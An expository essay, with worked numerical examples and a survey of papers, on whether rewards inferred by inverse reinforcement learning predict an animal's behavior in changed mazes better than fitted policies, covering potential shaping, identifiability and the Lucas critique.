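# Do Inferred Rewards Predict Behavior in Changed Environments? A Test of Explanation Against Curve Fitting

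## What is the difference between an inferred reward and a fitted policy?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for estimating what an agent wants from a record of its behavior, such as a rat's turns in a maze, a driver's lane changes or the path of a hand towards a cup. The estimate is a reward function, which assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Researchers who study human movement call the procedure inverse optimal control and work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. According to the theory of inverse planning in psychology, ordinary people do something similar when they infer a goal from someone else's movements.

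An inferred reward may identify something in the animal that produces its behavior, or it may only redescribe that behavior in terms of wanting. The simplest alternative model leaves out wanting and is just a table of how often the animal took each action in each place. One proposed way to distinguish these possibilities is to change the environment and see which model still predicts what the animal does. Most of the terms used to describe this test come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act for reward.

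### Environment, policy, reward and planner

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) starts from the Markov decision process, the framework that most of the field uses. It has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, and dynamics, which give the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. States, actions and dynamics together make up the environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

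The boundary between agent and environment need not be the surface of the body. A model of reaching can treat the arm's muscles and joints as part of the environment, so adding a weight to the wrist changes the environment even though the room stays the same.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It can be a lookup table ("at the junction, go left 70% of the time") and need not include the agent's goal.

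A reward function $R$ does mention it. Modelers often build $R$ as a weighted sum of features, say 2 points for food minus 0.1 for every step, so that estimating the reward comes down to estimating a few weights. Rewards further off count for less, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value, two steps away for 0.81, and ten steps away for about 0.35. Reward, discount and dynamics together give every action a long-run worth, its action value:

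$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the state the agent reaches. It equals the $Q$ of the best action there or, if the run ends in that state, the state's reward $R(s')$. An action that brings no immediate reward can still have a high $Q$ if it leads to a state with a high value.

A planner is the procedure that turns a reward function and an environment into a policy. The strictest planner always takes the action with the highest $Q$. People and animals are less tidy than that, and many models use softmax choice instead, in which better actions are more frequent but worse ones still occur:

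$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. With two actions, the formula depends only on $\beta$ times the difference between their values, as *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* shows by rewriting it. A low estimate of $\beta$ may mean that participants choose at random or that the model is missing whatever drives their choices, according to *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*.

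The choice of planner is an assumption, and every inferred reward inherits it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, work with three common ones: the strict optimizer, softmax over the optimal values, and a "soft-optimal" planner that earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied and counts future bonuses into the value of each state. For a single choice with nothing after it, the softmax and soft-optimal planners can give identical probabilities. Over a long route they can drift apart. (Lazzati and Metelli divide by $\beta$ where the formula above multiplies, so in their notation a large $\beta$ means more random choice.)

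### Two models of one record

One way to model recorded behavior is to estimate the policy directly from the observed states and actions. With a handful of states, this means counting how often each action occurs in each state. With many states, it means training a classifier that takes a state and returns action probabilities, a method roboticists call behavioral cloning. The resulting fitted policy involves no reward or planning step.

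The other way is IRL. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. One use they had in mind was to learn what reward a natural system optimizes. Arora and Doshi summarize most of the later methods as a loop. The modeler treats the behavior as the solution of a Markov decision process whose reward is missing, and guesses a reward. A planner solves the process under that guess, and the modeler compares the result with the observed behavior and adjusts the guess. These steps repeat until the difference is small enough.

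*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that IRL usually needs a model of the environment, or access to the environment itself, and generally takes more computation than fitting a policy directly. However, IRL can generalize better.

Either the reward or the policy can be the simpler description of behavior, depending on the case. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recommends asking which one is simpler before choosing a method. In a maze with fifty junctions and one piece of food, a table of turns needs fifty numbers, while the reward may need only one. But that one number can't predict any turns without the map and the planner, so a fair count of the reward model's complexity has to include them.

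### A junction in numbers

Suppose a camera films an animal at a T-shaped junction 1,000 times. The left arm leads to food and the right arm to nothing, and each run ends once the animal enters an arm. The animal turns left 989 times.

Fitting a policy only requires dividing 989 by 1,000, which gives 98.9% left and 1.1% right. The calculation doesn't use any information about the food or the layout of the maze.

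To infer a reward, give the empty arm a worth of 0 and let $r$ stand for the unknown worth of the food. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 5$ as given. The food lies one step beyond the junction, so turning left has a value of $0.9r$ and turning right a value of 0. Now run the loop. A guess of $r = 0.5$ makes the difference in value 0.45, and multiplying by 5 gives 2.25, for which the softmax formula returns 90.5% left turns. That is too few. A guess of 1.2 returns 99.6%, which is too many. At $r = 1$,

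$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5 \times 0.9}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4.5}} \approx 0.989$$

and the reward model matches the record. Food worth 1, a discount of 0.9 and an inverse temperature of 5 yield the same 98.9% that counting gave.

The softmax planner allows for some error, which makes it possible to infer that the food is rewarding. A strict optimizer that wanted the food would turn left every time, but the record contains 11 right turns. All 1,000 choices can be optimal only if both arms have the same value, and a reward that values them equally implies no preference between them, in this maze or any other.

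Now swap the arms, so that the left turn leads to nothing and the right turn to the food, and assume that the animal knows of the swap. The fitted policy has one entry for the junction and the entry has not moved: 98.9% left. The reward model keeps $r = 1$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the planner runs again on the new maze. Turning left is now worth 0 and turning right 0.9, the exponent changes sign, and

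$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4.5}} \approx 0.011$$

So one model predicts 989 left turns in the next thousand runs and the other predicts 11.

The reward model's prediction depends on what the modeler assumes the animal knows. The planner has to use the maze as the animal believes it to be, because an animal that wants food but has not noticed the swap will keep turning left for a while, as the fitted policy predicts. An experimenter who overlooks this could mistake ignorance for habit. The prediction also depends on what the modeler assigned the reward of 1 to. A reward for turning left, whatever lies there, would have fitted the record equally well, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this ambiguity as inherent in IRL.

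### Held-out and cross-environment prediction

Scientists normally guard against curve fitting by testing a model on data that was not used to fit it. Arora and Doshi describe the IRL version, in which the modeler withholds a few of the recorded trajectories and compares the model's choices with those in the withheld set. This test, called held-out prediction, uses new data from the same environment as the old. It catches some failures. If the modeler had seen only ten runs, all of them left turns, counting would have given 100% left, and the first right turn in new data would have exposed the error.

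At the junction, however, both models assign 98.9% to the left turn and 1.1% to the right, so comparing their scores on held-out runs in the unchanged maze cannot distinguish them, no matter how many runs there are.

Cross-environment prediction requires more. The modeler fits a model in one environment, changes the environment, and predicts behavior in the new one without refitting. The ban on refitting is essential because anyone who filmed another thousand runs after the swap and counted again would have a good policy for the swapped maze.

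The distinction is old in mathematical psychology. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, compare cross-validation with what they call the generalization criterion. Both estimate a model's parameters on one sample. Cross-validation then tests the model on a second sample from the same experimental design, while the generalization criterion uses a new design. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008) applied the criterion to eight models of how people learn to choose. Participants played two gambling tasks, and each model was used to predict a participant's choices on one task with the parameters estimated from the other.

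The reason to test IRL in changed environments is the hope that an inferred reward will transfer where a fitted policy does not. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that a reward defines a task more transferably than a policy does. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics of its training data, while a reward can transfer "in principle".

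### What can change

Experiments and theorems on this question vary four things: the starting place, the layout, the dynamics and the value of the outcome. Each can also be varied at the junction. The reward model's figures below use the same $r$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as before, except where the change is to $r$ itself.

| Kind of change | At the junction | Reward model | Fitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
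| Starting place | The animal begins in a side chamber where no recorded run began. One passage leads to the junction, the other to an empty dead end. | 98.3% take the passage to the junction | No prediction |
| Layout | The two arms swap places. | 1.1% left | 98.9% left |
| Dynamics | The floor is slippery, and one turn in five carries the animal into the opposite arm. | 93.7% try to go left | 98.9% left |
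| Value of the outcome | The animal has eaten its fill, and food is now worth 0. | 50% left | 98.9% left |

The figure for the starting place comes from looking two steps ahead. The junction has a value of 0.9, so the passage that leads to it has a value of 0.81, and the softmax formula then gives the figure. The table of counts has no row for the side chamber. If the fitted policy were a trained classifier, it would return a probability there based on similar states, and the quality of that guess would depend on how similar they are.

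Mathematically, a new layout is a special case of new dynamics, because moving a wall or a maze arm changes where a step leads. Separate names are still useful because experimenters make the two changes in different ways. A change of layout moves walls, routes or food, while a change of dynamics in the narrow sense leaves everything in place and alters what an action does, as when a floor is slippery or a force pushes a moving hand sideways. Villin and colleagues also count the distribution of starting states as part of the dynamics. In their examples, a robotics laboratory can easily vary the placement, mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator can vary the condition of the road.

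Some changes separate the models much better than others. On the slippery floor, where one turn in five goes astray, the old policy still leads to the correct arm. Over 100 runs it predicts about 99 attempts to go left and the reward model predicts about 94, so an experimenter would need many animals to tell them apart. After the swap, the predictions for 100 runs are 99 and 1. The slippery floor result does not support the claim by Arora and Doshi, following Russell, that even slight changes to the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, are likely to make a learned policy unusable.

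Changing the value of the outcome differs from the other interventions because it changes only the reward and leaves the states, actions and dynamics as they were. The modeler cannot get the new reward from the old record, so they have to measure it another way, for instance by watching how much the animal eats when the food is free, and put it into the reward function before running the planner. The intervention therefore tests whether the animal's behavior depends on how much it wants the food. If the food has lost its value and the animal still turns left 989 times in 1,000, the reward of 1 that the modeler inferred was never the value of the food.

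## Why would prediction in a changed environment show that a reward explains behavior?

The argument for testing an inferred reward in a changed environment has three steps:

1. For any recorded behavior, some reward makes that behavior optimal. So a good fit to the record is no evidence that the agent wants what the reward describes.
2. A reward and a planner together predict what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. A fitted policy predicts the old behavior again or predicts nothing.
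3. If the reward's predictions come true in the new environment and the fitted policy's don't, then the agent's behavior probably depends on what the reward describes.

### A reward that fits any record

Researchers who study movement often look for a cost function that a person's movements minimize. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) point out in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* that at least one always exists, "minimize deviations from the observed behavior", which makes whatever the person did optimal.

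The same trick works at the T-junction, where the animal turned left 989 times in 1,000. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for how often the animal took action $a$ in state $s$, and pay it for doing what it usually does:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

With $\beta = 5$, a left turn earns −0.002 and a right turn −0.902. The difference is 0.9, the same as with food worth 1, so softmax choice again gives 98.9% left turns, even though this reward is defined without reference to food.

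Longer routes don't expose the trick. Under the soft-optimal planner, which values varied choices, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

If all later states have a value of 0, then $Q(s,a)$ equals $R(s,a)$. The sum is then the total of the recorded frequencies, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So every state has a value of 0, and neither later states nor the dynamics affect the present choice. If an experimenter moves any wall in the maze but the states and the available turns stay the same, this reward still yields the recorded policy, because it only restates the table of counts.

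The food reward and the repetition reward fit the record equally well, as do many others. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and treated it as a central difficulty of IRL.

A reward can be constructed to fit a policy, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that no reward of the standard kind can express certain tasks, including some that consist of a set of acceptable behaviors. Suppose an animal always passes two junctions, and a modeler wants a reward under which left-left and right-right are equally good and any mixture is worse. For left-left to beat right-left, left must give more reward than right at the first junction. For left-left to beat left-right, left must give more reward at the second. But then left-left also beats right-right, so the two can't tie. If the modeler adds the animal's earlier turn to the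 description of the state, a suitable reward is easy to write down.

A good fit is also stronger evidence if the modeler restricts the rewards in advance. Suppose the modeler allows only rewards for reaching a place, and one rewarded place accounts for the animal's turns at all fifty junctions of a maze. That would be a strange coincidence if the animal had no interest in the place. So a good fit loses value as evidence only to the extent that the modeler was free to pick any reward after seeing the behavior.

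### How much a success or a failure tells the experimenter

After the arms of the junction swap places, a right turn has a probability of 0.989 under the food reward and 0.011 under the fitted policy. One right turn therefore multiplies the odds of the food reward over the fitted policy by about 90.

The slippery floor is far less informative because the two models' predictions are close. If the food reward is correct, the average run there shifts the log odds by about 0.06, compared with 4.4 after the swap. About 74 runs on the slippery floor would provide as much evidence as one run in the swapped maze.

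This evidence counts only against models that made a different prediction. A reward for the smell of food predicts the same right turns as a reward for food, so the swap gives no reason to prefer either.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the modeler may be right about what the animal wants but wrong about how much it discounts delayed rewards. Suppose the animal does want the food and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, but the modeler assumes 0.5. To fit the record, the modeler needs food to be worth 1.8, because 0.5 × 1.8 is again 0.9, and the fit is as good as before. Then the experimenter moves the food five steps beyond the junction. The animal turns left 95% of the time, while the modeler predicted 57%.

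*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* analyzes this problem in general and finds that very mild errors in the assumed planner, including its discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A test in a changed environment therefore tests the reward, the planner and the assumed beliefs together, and a failure does not show which of them was wrong.

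### Where the argument comes from

Economists ran into this problem when they began using forecasting models to advise governments. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), examined models of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

in which $y$ describes the state of the economy, $x$ includes whatever the government controls, $\varepsilon$ stands for random shocks, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two tax plans, an economist would put each into $x$, leave $\theta$ alone and run the model forward. Lucas objected that $F$ and $\theta$ summarize the decision rules of households and firms, who chose those rules to suit the conditions they expected. If the government changes the conditions and people understand the change, they will change their rules, and $\theta$ will change as well. In the vocabulary of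 IRL, $\theta$ is a fitted policy and the government's plan is part of the environment.

His simplest example is a household that spends a fixed fraction of its permanent income, roughly the steady income it expects in the long run. The household can't tell right away whether a raise will last, so it estimates permanent income from past incomes, giving each year $\lambda$ times the weight of the year after it. An economist could watch this household for years and fit its spending very well with a formula based on past incomes.

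Now the government announces a permanent supplement of 100 a year. If the household spends 90% of its permanent income, and believes the announcement, it spends 90 more at once. The economist's formula treats the supplement like any other raise. With an annual discount factor $\delta$, it predicts extra spending in year $n$ of

$$90\,(1 - \delta \lambda^{n})$$

If, for example, $\delta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, that is 30 in the first year, 48 in the second and 61 in the third. The error eventually disappears here, but Lucas showed that it never does for a supplement that grows exponentially.

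The forecasting errors are larger in Lucas's tax example. An investment tax credit cuts the tax bill of a firm that buys equipment, and the standard forecasts assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to lapse have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that if a credit was off for an average of five years and then on for an average of one, its effect on the capital firms want to hold would be about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

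Lucas didn't dispute that the models forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this was no evidence about what would happen under a different government policy. This is the distinction between held-out and cross-environment prediction. He also restricted his claim to changes that people know about. He saw no hope of predicting how people's decision rules would change when a government makes unannounced choices that follow no pattern. He credited the view to the economists Frank Knight and John Muth.

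However, Lucas reasoned in the opposite direction from an experimenter testing an inferred reward. He assumed that people choose optimally and concluded that fitted rules will fail when conditions change. The experimenter sees a fitted rule fail and a planner succeed, and concludes that the agent pursues the reward. Lucas's conclusion follows from his premises, but the third step of the experimenter's argument is only probable, because something other than the pursuit of that reward could have produced the same behavior.

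Machine learning researchers came to the idea for practical reasons. The Gradient quotes Ng and Russell's view that a reward is the most transferable definition of a task, which is a claim about tasks. An engineer who knows what a driver is trying to achieve can have a different car achieve it on a different road, whether or not the reward describes anything in the driver's head. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) label the claim a "presupposition" and list it under learning by imitation. The slides list modeling animals, with bee foraging and birdsong as examples, as a separate motive for IRL. Using transfer to test what an animal wants therefore treats an engineering assumption as a hypothesis about the animal.

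In psychology, the idea applied to models in general. The generalization criterion, which tests a model under a new experimental design, goes back to a proposal by Mosier in 1951. Busemeyer and Wang formalized it and gave an example of how misleading a good fit can be. They generated artificial choices between gambles from a known formula, so they knew the right answer. They fitted three models to the choices in 17 gambles with small and medium payoffs and used the models to predict choices in 12 gambles with large payoffs. The numbers below measure how much worse each model did than the true formula, so lower is better.

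| Model | Error on the fitted gambles (AIC, which penalizes extra parameters) | Error on the new gambles (G²) |
|---|---|---|
| Too simple, one parameter | 841 | 6,420 |
| Very flexible, six parameters | 45 | 74,216 |
| Based on a sound principle, two parameters | 177 | 272 |

The flexible model had the best fit but by far the worst predictions. The two-parameter model did well on the new gambles because it accounted for people's greater difficulty telling gambles apart when the outcomes vary widely. A larger sample would not have helped the standard methods, because they favor the more complex model as data accumulate.

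Busemeyer and Wang set three conditions for the method. The original design must yield precise parameter estimates, and the models must make clearly different predictions in the new design. The parameters must also stay the same across both designs, a theoretical assumption that the researcher needs to defend.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of understanding a system by treating it as if it were trying to achieve something. But we can treat almost anything this way. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is different, because it would probably change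 its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but there is ice, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

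$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, these figures trade places and a mouse that wants cheese should choose left. The more interesting change is to the ice. Suppose it now sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, with the cheese back on the right. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7, so a mouse that wants the cheese and understands the ice should set off away from it.

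The mouse has to know about the change, and Kenton and colleagues let it learn through repeated trials, so their criterion doesn't require planning. A mouse that gradually forms a new habit on the new ice also adapts its policy and would pass. To test whether the mouse plans, an experimenter would have to teach it about the ice separately and look at its first few choices.

### Does a reward have to transfer in order to explain?

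The weak claim is that transfer is good evidence for a reward. On this view, if a reward predicts behavior in several changed environments, we have some reason to believe it, but an untested reward might still be correct. The strong claim is that a reward explains behavior only if it transfers. Berniker and colleagues come close to the strong claim when they write that a cost function that can't predict movement in other settings is little more than curve fitting.

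One objection to the strong claim is that there are other sources of evidence. An experimenter might record from an animal's brain and find neurons whose firing follows the inferred reward, without changing the maze. Such a comparison requires a detailed model of the animal. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes a method that infers an agent's beliefs about its task as well as its reward. The paper tests the method on a neuroscience task, catching fireflies in virtual reality, but uses simulated agents, which have no brains to record from. A neuroscientist could look in brain recordings for beliefs and rewards estimated this way.

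But neural recordings from an unchanged environment have the same ambiguity as behavior. At the junction, the difference in value between the arms is 0.9, and the log odds of turning left are five times that, or 4.5. So a neuron that encodes the value of the food would look the same as one that encodes the strength of a habit. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change something, perhaps by swapping the arms or stimulating the neurons to see whether the animal acts as if the food were better.

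I think stimulation gives real evidence without a new maze, so the objection defeats the strong claim as a rule about what experimenters must do. But it doesn't show that a reward could explain an animal's behavior and still lead to wrong predictions, even with the right planner, after a change the animal understood.

Rewards can also change. A hungry animal wants food and a full one doesn't, so a reward inferred from hungry animals will mispredict full ones, even though hunger was the right explanation for the original behavior. Berniker and colleagues suggest that people might similarly use different costs for different movements, or that their costs might change as they get used to a task.

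The usual reply is to include hunger in the state, so that food is worth 1 to a hungry animal and 0 to a full one. That rule stays fixed while the animal's condition varies. But a modeler who can rewrite the reward after every failed prediction can explain any behavior, because any series of behaviors is optimal for some series of rewards. Together, the revisions amount to a reward for repeating whatever the animal did. So the modeler has to say in advance which changes should affect the reward and by how much, or measure the new reward independently.

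Berniker and colleagues draw this kind of line when they note that a bowl of cherries and a bowl of pits are different rewards, but that the effort of moving the arm should not depend on which one the hand holds. Busemeyer and Wang allow researchers to re-estimate some parameters under the new design, provided that every competing model gets the same number of new ones. These restrictions narrow the strong claim, so that a reward has to transfer only across changes that, according to the modeler's own theory, do not affect it.

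The last objection is that successful prediction doesn't show that the brain represents the reward. The winning model in Busemeyer and Wang's simulation assumed that people value money in proportion to its amount, but the formula that generated the choices did not. So a model can predict well in a changed environment and still be wrong about what happens in the brain. An animal that follows a simple rule, such as turning towards the smell of food, would also pass the test at the swapped junction without planning or storing a value for the food.

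This is correct, but it is an objection to reading too much into success. The strong claim is only that explanation requires transfer. Success at the swapped junction does show that the animal's turns depend on where the food is, which the table of counts leaves out. Further changes can rule out particular shortcuts. For example, when the cheese is on the right and the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, a mouse that follows the smell turns right, while one that plans turns left.

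A changed environment can also show that the goal belongs to something other than the system under test. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater starts cooling the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

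## Which changes of environment can an inferred reward predict?

Suppose the animal at the T-junction has no interest in food and likes turning left. Its reward is 0.9 for a left turn, 0 for a right turn, and 0 for reaching either arm. The animal receives the 0.9 as it turns, so no discount applies, and the values of the two turns differ by 0.9, as they did under the food reward. With $\beta = 5$, softmax choice again gives 98.9% left turns. But once the arms swap places, the food reward predicts 1.1% left turns, while the left-turn reward still predicts 98.9%.

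The repetition reward, which the animal earned by doing whatever it usually did, could be dismissed as a mathematical contrivance, but the left-turn reward is plausible because an animal might well favor one side. A modeler who claims that rewards transfer to new environments therefore has to know for which changes the recorded behavior determines a single prediction and for which it allows several.

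### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the general pattern behind this pair of rewards in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Assign each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with 0 for the end of a run. Then add to the original reward, for every step from $s$ to $s'$,

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent earns extra for reaching a state with a high potential and pays for leaving it. Over a whole route the discounted extras cancel:

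$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every route out of $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount. All the action values in a state shift by the same number, which changes neither a strict optimizer's choices nor softmax choice probabilities. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this operation, called potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

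If the potential is 1 in the food arm and 0 everywhere else, entering the food arm from the junction gives a reward of $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, and eating the food gives $1 - 1 = 0$. This is almost the left-turn reward, which instead gives 0.9 for turning left. In the recorded maze, turning left and entering the food arm are the same event.

After the swap they are different events, so it matters how the modeler wrote the reward down. A reward over state, action and landing place moves with the food, and it correctly predicts 1.1% left turns. A reward over state and action alone has no slot for the landing place, so the modeler has to average over the places to which the action leads:

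$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The old dynamics $T$ are now baked into the reward. If the planner runs on new dynamics $T^*$, the reward is off by

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \left[ T(s' \mid s,a) - T^*(s' \mid s,a) \right] \Phi(s')$$

For the swap, this makes the left turn 0.9 too attractive and the right turn 0.9 too unattractive. The combined error of 1.8 turns the correct difference of −0.9 into +0.9.

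Letting the reward depend on the landing place does not solve the problem, because the modeler could still add a reward of 5 for turning left *into an empty arm*. No left turn ended in an empty arm in the recorded maze, so the record does not constrain that number, but every left turn earns it after the swap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls the general version $S'$-redistribution. The modeler may move reward between an action's landing places as long as the action's average reward stays the same, and may assign any reward to landings that never happen.

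Shaping also depends on the discount factor. If the animal becomes more impatient, so that $\gamma$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the food reward predicts 92.4% left turns in the original maze, while the left-turn reward still predicts 98.9%.

### All the rewards that fit one record

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards over state and action that fit a given policy. They assume the soft-optimal planner and take the policy, the dynamics, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as known exactly. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then exactly one reward produces the policy and gives the states those values:

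$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The modeler can therefore choose $n$ entries freely. In a maze with fifty junctions and two turns at each, that is fifty of the hundred entries.

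The T-junction has free values for the junction, the food arm and the empty arm, with the last held at 0 here. Every row of the table fits the 98.9% exactly.

| Value of junction | Value of food arm | Reward for left turn | Reward for right turn | Reward for food | Left turns after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.902 | 0 | 98.9% |
| 0.902 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 98.9% |
| 0.902 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
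| 0.902 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1% |

The top row is the repetition reward. The modeler can get any percentage strictly between 0 and 100 for the swapped maze by raising or lowering the value of the food arm further. So a correct prediction there is impressive only if the modeler committed to a row beforehand.

### Starting places, dynamics and discount factors

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study when a reward inferred in one environment must have the same optimal policies as the true reward in another. They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and an environment in which the agent can reach every state. Under these assumptions, they find that transfer to new starting states is trivial to guarantee, but transfer to arbitrary dynamics or discount factors is impossible to guarantee.

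The guarantee for starting states is trivial because a policy already specifies an action for every state. Two rewards with the same best action in every state therefore predict the same behavior from any starting point. The fitted policy also has an action for every state, so a correct prediction from a new starting point within the recorded maze is no evidence for a reward.

This theorem does not cover the side chamber in the earlier table of changes, because no recorded run went through it. The prediction that 98.3% of runs would take the passage to the junction required the extra assumption that the passages carry no reward of their own. Under that assumption, the left-turn reward also predicts 98.3%, because the junction is worth 0.9 to an animal that wants to turn left there.

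"Impossible to guarantee" means that for any record, rival rewards fit equally well and predict something else. Predictions under new dynamics may still be correct. Skalse and Abate also require exactly the same optimal policies. They expect small changes in the dynamics or the discount factor to produce only small errors, but leave the analysis to later work.

They also note that the result may not apply if the modeler restricts the rewards in advance. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal.

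A more common restriction is to let rewards depend only on the state. At the junction, this rules out the left-turn reward and requires the food arm to be worth 1 more than the empty one. Cao and colleagues give the conditions under which a single environment is then enough to identify the reward, up to a constant added to every entry. Some engineers use the same restriction when they transfer learned rewards between simulated robots.

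The restriction can also be refuted, since in a larger maze most policies don't fit any reward of this kind. But a good fit doesn't prove that the animal has such a reward, because an animal that likes turning left may live in a maze where a preference for certain places would also explain its turns.

### Watching the agent in two environments

Instead of assuming that turns carry no reward, the modeler can film the animal in a second maze. Let $d$ be how much more the animal gets for turning left than for turning right, and $g$ how much more the food arm is worth than the empty arm. The original maze gives

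$$d + 0.9g = 0.9$$

If the animal turns left in 1.1% of runs after the swap, the swapped maze gives

$$d - 0.9g = -0.9$$

and the solution is $d = 0$ and $g = 1$. The animal wants the food and doesn't care about the direction. If it turned left half the time after the swap, the second equation would have 0 on the right, and the solution would be $d = 0.45$ and $g = 0.5$, a mixture of the two motives. The swapped maze has now become part of the data used for fitting, so testing the result takes a third maze.

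Observing an animal's turns in two mazes still doesn't fully determine its rewards. Arms worth 101 and 100 would produce the same turns as arms worth 1 and 0. The difference matters once the animal can refuse to enter either arm.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents that share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. The formula above then expresses the reward in two ways, and equating them gives $nk$ linear equations for the $2n$ unknown state values. If the two environments differ enough, either the data identify the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both records. Two records can therefore refute the claim that an agent pursues a reward, which a single record can never do under their assumptions.

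*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test of whether two environments differ enough. The test uses a matrix with one block row for each action $a$, which contains $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ side by side, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the superscripts 1 and 2 denote the environments. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2n - 1$. The condition held in all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments tested, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for a grid of 100 squares whose two versions differed only in how often a step went astray, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other.

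A small change of environment can determine the reward in principle but still give a poor estimate of it. Suppose the modeler films 1,000 runs in the original maze and 1,000 on the slippery floor, where one turn in five goes astray. The second equation becomes $d + 0.54g = 0.54$, which together with the first has a unique solution. But the estimate of $g$ depends on the small difference between the two records, so chance variation gives it a standard error of about 0.18. The swap would give a standard error of 0.05 for the same number of runs. If only one turn in a hundred went astray, the standard error would be 4.7 for a true value of 1, and the modeler could hardly tell whether the animal likes the food or avoids it.

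*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme case with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 for being in state 1. The actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and a tiny effect in the other. This pair of environments passes the rank condition, yet an inferred reward of −1 for being in state 1 fits the recorded behavior in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the soft-optimal planner stays 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the inferred one.

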